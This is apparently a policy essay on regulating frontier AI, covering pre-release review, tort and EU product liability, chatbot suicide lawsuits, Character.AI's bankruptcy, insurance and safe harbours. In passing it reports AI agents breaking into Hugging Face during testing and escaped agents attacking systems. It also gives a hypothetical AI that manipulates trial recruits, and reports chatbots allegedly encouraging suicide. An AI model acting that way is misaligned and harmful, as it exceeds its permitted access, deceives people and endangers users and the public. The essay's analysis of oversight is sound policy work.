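The least burdensome option is to require early notice of large training runs, as the EU already does. Officials learn little about the danger from this notice, but it gives them time to prepare tests and book computing capacity.

Review before staff use would catch more, but it would also create many more files. If developers tried out ten models internally for every one they released, the 30 files a year would become 300, and the regulator might soon resemble the EPA. The regulator could limit the duty to models that pass a capability threshold, or to when a developer first lets a model act on its own with access to valuable systems. Both limits depend on the developer's own tests, at least until officials can check them.

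A regulator could instead keep a few people at each company all year, as American bank supervisors do at the largest banks. This is feasible with only about five developers, and officials who already knew a company's systems wouldn't have to spend the first week of each review learning them. The UK institute has made a start by testing the monitors that companies use to watch their own AI agents. The usual worry is that resident officials come to see things the company's way or leave to work for it. These officials would also be attractive targets for spies.

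Repeated review after release deals best with new scaffolding and new jailbreaks. The developer might have to resubmit its model every six months and whenever it adds a powerful tool. Anthropic's proposal, which the Institute for Security and Technology compares to aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse a deployment, but the government couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

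Delay also does more harm in AI than in most industries, because any lead one model has over others is short. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a hospital had that long to repair its software with a closed model before criminals could download an equally capable one, a 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the time. Giving vetted defenders access during the review would avoid much of this loss.

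The other way to reduce the cost is to pay for more reviewers so that reviews finish sooner. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, which is $69 million more than it has. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. With 30 releases a year and the earlier example's $5 million in lost revenue per day of delay, shortening every review by one day would save developers $150 million a year, more than twice the extra budget.

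Funding won't immediately give a regulator the experts it needs. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress it was hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring.

Developers could pay for the reviewers. If five of them shared the extra cost, each would pay about $14 million a year. Chemical companies already pay fees towards the EPA's work, but the EPA's authority to collect them was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it only that month, in a temporary spending law (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). A frontier regulator that relied on fees would need more secure funding, or it could lose its testers just when a model needed review.

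## What can liability law reach today, and how does it combine with prior review?

If a reviewer misses a fault, or no one reviews the system, the people harmed have to sue for compensation under tort law. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

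### What a claimant must prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. In the earlier example, where a criminal used the developer's model to shut down a hospital's systems, each of these can be hard for the hospital to prove.

A duty of care is easiest to establish when somebody is physically injured, as a patient might be while the hospital's systems are down. American courts recognise a duty for purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so the hospital might not recover its lost income. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human agent would be liable for fraud, but software isn't a legal person, so under current law the customer may have nobody to sue. Ramakrishnan wants courts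 to require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

To show a lack of care, the hospital would probably start with the developer's own finding that testers got past the filter once in fifty attempts. Weil argues that courts would ask only whether the developer took standard precautions, not whether it should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees and has a good precedent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent simply by selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use.

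Causation may be the hardest step. The hospital must show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the attack. Suppose a careful developer's filter would have failed once in 500 attempts, and that the attempts are independent. A criminal willing to make 200 attempts would have had about a 33% chance of getting past that filter, so it would probably have stopped the attack and the hospital could win. But if the criminal were willing to make 500 attempts, the chance would have been 63%, and the hospital would lose on this point even though the developer was just as careless.

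The developer will also blame the criminal. That defence is fairly weak if releasing the model was careless precisely because it risked that kind of crime. A company that built a filter against hacking, for example, can hardly call hacking unforeseeable. The developer has a better defence if it let people download the model, because it then has no record of what the criminal asked, and the hospital may be unable to prove which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to make models downloadable, which is the riskier way to release them.

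Courts sometimes relax the rules when those rules would prevent a whole class of victims from recovering damages. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by the drug DES seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. Under this approach, three AI developers with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market would pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million towards a $100 million loss. But every manufacturer's DES was the same drug, whereas one developer's AI model may be far less useful to criminals than another's. Dividing damages by market share would then make the careful developer pay for harm caused by its rivals' carelessness.

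Liability law is also hard to use when each victim loses only a little. If thieves use AI to take $300 from each of 100,000 people, the total is $30 million, but nobody will pay an expert witness $20,000 to recover $300. A class action could combine the claims if they have enough in common, but they may not, because the thieves may have used several models and tricked each victim in a different way.

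Product liability lets some claimants win without proving carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, for instance because it was less safe than consumers could reasonably expect or because the manufacturer rejected a reasonable and safer design. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product or a service. Product liability also requires a company to have supplied something, so it probably wouldn't cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, but if its main loss was the cost of investigating and cleaning up, it might have trouble showing that OpenAI owed it a duty of care.

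### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has made several of these steps easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, except free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. Claimants must prove that a defect in the product caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

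Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but a criminal's contribution to the harm does not reduce its liability.

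The presumption about safety rules links liability to the AI Act, because a company that broke the Act's requirements would find it harder to defend itself in court. This link is weak for now because legislators postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to December 2027.

The directive also leaves out many victims of the harms people fear from frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. An injured patient could therefore sue over the attack on the hospital, but the hospital couldn't. Someone who lost only money to a fraudster couldn't sue either. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific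 knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence.

Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany published a draft bill in 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges would have to apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allowed.

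The hospital might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. In negligence cases, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the hospital would have to use national negligence law, which varies by country.

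### The chatbot cases

The first large group of American lawsuits concerns the effects of chatbots on their users' mental health. In 2024 a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

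In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the company was liable. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle that case and four related ones. Settlements can compensate families sooner than a trial, but they leave no ruling on defect or causation that later claimants could use.

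OpenAI faces similar suits. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch its GPT-4o model before a rival's. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against the company on one day that November.

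On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to cut down on the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

Some of these allegations may fail, but they are probably easier to prove than the hospital's claim would be. The victim is known, a chat log usually records what the model wrote, and no criminal intervened between the company and the harm. If these cases succeeded, they would show that tort law can address harm from a chatbot's conversations, but they would be much weaker evidence that it can address harm from a computer worm.

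### What claimants can recover from a bankrupt company

Winning a case is worth little if the defendant can't pay. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle. Legal liability was only part of the company's explanation. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, adds that the company had struggled to earn revenue.

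The company used Chapter 11, a procedure that lets a business keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets or the restructuring of its debts. A filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first, and injured people share what is left with the other ordinary creditors.

Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney bid $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

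Suppose a sale raises $32 million, and lenders and lawyers take $12 million of it. If ordinary creditors are owed $50 million and injured users $30 million, the remaining $20 million would cover 25 cents of each dollar owed, so a family with a $4 million judgment would receive $1 million. The family might recover more by suing someone else, such as a wealthier business partner or the founders. The families in the settled cases had also sued Google, but many victims of a small AI company will have no such defendant.

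The product can also stay on the market after the company that owed the damages goes bankrupt, because a buyer in bankruptcy can often take the assets free of old claims. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general gave the court their conditions for any buyer, which included proper age checks, safeguards for users in crisis, and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The company had already stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as under 18, but the states warned that a buyer could reverse this voluntary change.

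In effect, the states were asking for safety conditions before a new owner took over an app with more than 20 million monthly users. The bankruptcy gave them a chance to ask, two years after the first lawsuit over a death. A regulator with the power to set conditions before launch would not have needed to wait for the bankruptcy.

### Insurance

Insurance could pay victims when a developer can't, but some insurers are ceasing to cover this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A small company might discover after an accident that its general liability policy doesn't cover harm caused by its chatbot. It may be able to buy separate AI cover, but that will also have limits.

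There may not be enough insurance available to cover an AI catastrophe. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's registration statement, as amended on 10 November, in which the company warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

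A legislature could still require developers to carry insurance up to some amount. A developer then couldn't release a model that no insurer would cover, so insurers would act much like licensing authorities. They would have a strong financial reason to examine the model carefully, but only for losses up to the policy limit.

### A lawsuit to prevent harm

Courts can also order people to stop doing something dangerous. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). By the following day, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

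The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that the companies are unlawfully pursuing superintelligence and AI that improves itself, and they cite cyberattacks by escaped agents as evidence that the companies can't control their systems.

The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show for a disaster that hasn't happened. The judge would also have to decide, without a regulator's technical staff, whether frontier AI is too dangerous to develop, a question on which experts disagree. An order to stop all development would be crude, but a narrower one, with tests and conditions for restarting, would require the court to supervise the companies for years. Either order would bind only the companies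 in the case, so a developer in China could carry on.

### Why liability may discourage safety research

The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It includes a statement about insurance that Anthropic had filed two days earlier. Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose the risk, but a company without such a reason might decide to put less in writing.

Ramakrishnan thinks this is a general defect of liability. A developer that tests for a danger creates evidence that its model can cause the harm, which helps a claimant prove causation. The test is also evidence that the developer knew of the danger, which may persuade a jury to add punitive damages. These punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. Makers of chemicals and drugs have the same incentive not to test, but regulators require them to. Frontier developers have much weaker testing duties,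 even though society depends on them to discover what their models can do.

Liability can also reward testing. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI used its test results to argue that it had been careful. The incentive therefore depends on what a developer expects to find. A developer confident of good results has a reason to test and publish them, while one that suspects a serious problem has a reason to stop testing, even though its tests would be the most useful to everyone else.

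Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to change this. A developer that lost a case could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had never hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable if it had never hired independent evaluators, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. These rules would make ignorance more expensive, but they take effect only if somebody sues and wins. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough and concludes that the law must make developers investigate their risks under independent supervision. In 2024, Ramakrishnan had argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and attributes the change of mind to the highly dangerous capabilities now emerging.

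### Harm too large to pay for

A developer has too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a developer that takes enough care can avoid paying damages altogether. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The table shows the expected costs under strict liability.

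| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost plus expected damages | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that looked only at its expected costs would choose the basic programme. Negligence works better if a court would excuse the developer for adopting the advanced programme, because the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if the court rightly insisted on the comprehensive programme, complying would cost the developer $200 million, against $60 million for the basic programme, so it would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if courts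 demand less care than society needs. A reviewer who could block the release could insist on the comprehensive programme.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts award punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries, and also for having released a system that deceives people to reach its goals and might have done much more harm.

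This works only if such near misses are common. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $5 trillion catastrophe, an average penalty of $5 billion would make the developer account for the full risk. A large company might be able to pay that. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the average penalty would have to be $500 billion. Weil recognises this limit and suggests that lawmakers may need to require approval before release as a backstop if near misses turn out to be rare.

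American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards would be valid if they reached ten or more times the compensation. If the people in the drug trial received $10 million between them, a $5 billion penalty would be 500 times that amount. The proposal would also make Ramakrishnan's problem worse, because a developer that could owe billions for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it. The proposal would therefore need compulsory incident reports and inspectors to check that companies made them.

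### What passing a review should be worth in court

If a model passes a regulator's review and later hurts someone, lawmakers or courts have to decide how passing affects the developer's liability. The table compares three possible rules.

| | Full immunity | Evidence of due care | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can victims sue? | No | Yes, but a jury may count the review in the developer's favour | Yes, as if there had been no review |
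| Developer's reason to seek a review | Strong | Moderate | Weak, unless the law requires it |
| Reason to fix faults found later | Weak | Fairly strong | Strong |
| Main danger | A mistake by the reviewer leaves victims with nothing | Juries may give too much weight to a shallow review | Careful developers gain no legal certainty |

Suppose that a month after passing review, the developer discovers a new way around its filter, with a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. A fix costs $20 million and would remove $50 million in expected damages if victims were certain to win in court. The developer would pay for the fix if passing review gave it no protection from liability, but would save money by doing nothing if passing gave it immunity. If the review counts as evidence, the fix is still worthwhile for the developer as long as victims would have more than a 40% chance of winning.

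American law on medical devices strikes a sensible compromise by giving manufacturers much more protection from lawsuits when the FDA has reviewed a device in depth. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe when the FDA had only cleared the device as similar to an older one. In 2008 it held that full FDA approval blocks most such claims. By that standard, a 30-day check of a frontier model should give its developer relatively little protection.

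*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour for developers who choose to be supervised by one of several competing private bodies, licensed by government. A developer that proved it met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable if one of its own agents escaped and caused harm.

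The hospital would probably be unable to sue a certified developer over the criminal's worm, unless releasing a filter that failed once in fifty attempts was gross negligence. In exchange, an outside body would have audited the developer's safety practices, which might be a good trade if the audits were strict. But the certificate would cover the company rather than a particular model, so a much more dangerous model might need no new check. Certifiers competing for clients may also be tempted to be lenient. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a careless certifier's licence, and all its clients would then lose their protection.

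Ball's scheme also depends on the liability it limits. A developer that doesn't expect to lose in court has little reason to pay for a safe harbour, so stronger tort law would make voluntary certification more attractive.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for compulsory federal standards but would not let compliance create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption in the developer's favour. Its wording seems to allow a jury to hear about the review and decide how much it proves. This approach preserves victims' rights if officials make a mistake, and developers don't need a reward for taking part because they are required to.

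For compulsory review, the middle rule seems best if it is narrow. The developer could cite the review only for the version officials examined and the risks it disclosed to them. This would give the developer a reason to disclose more, and it would still have to deal with the bypass it found a month later.

### Whether claimants can use what developers tell regulators

A review works best if the developer is frank, but claimants can use frank documents as evidence. The imagined developer might tell the regulator that its filter fails once in fifty attempts and explain why it considers this acceptable. If the hospital's lawyers can show that explanation to a jury, the next developer may write only that its filter "performs in line with industry practice".

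In American litigation, a claimant can normally demand relevant documents, and giving them to a regulator doesn't make them privileged. A court may still be able to obtain a file that journalists can't get because it is exempt from freedom of information law. In Europe, the disclosure rules in the new directive could apply to a developer's reports to the AI Office, although judges must protect trade secrets.

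Legislators could protect the submission without hiding the facts. Under the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, claimants can't use a company's report to the government as evidence or obtain drafts written solely for that report, but they can still demand other records of the incident. A similar rule for AI would deny the hospital only the explanation that the developer wrote for the regulator. The hospital could still get the original test results and question the engineers who ran the tests.

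That explanation might be the best evidence that the developer knowingly took an unreasonable risk, so the protection could make this harder to prove. It should end if the developer lied to the regulator or left out bad results. It should also end if the developer tells the jury that it passed the review, because the jury can't judge how much weight to give the review without knowing what the developer told the regulator.
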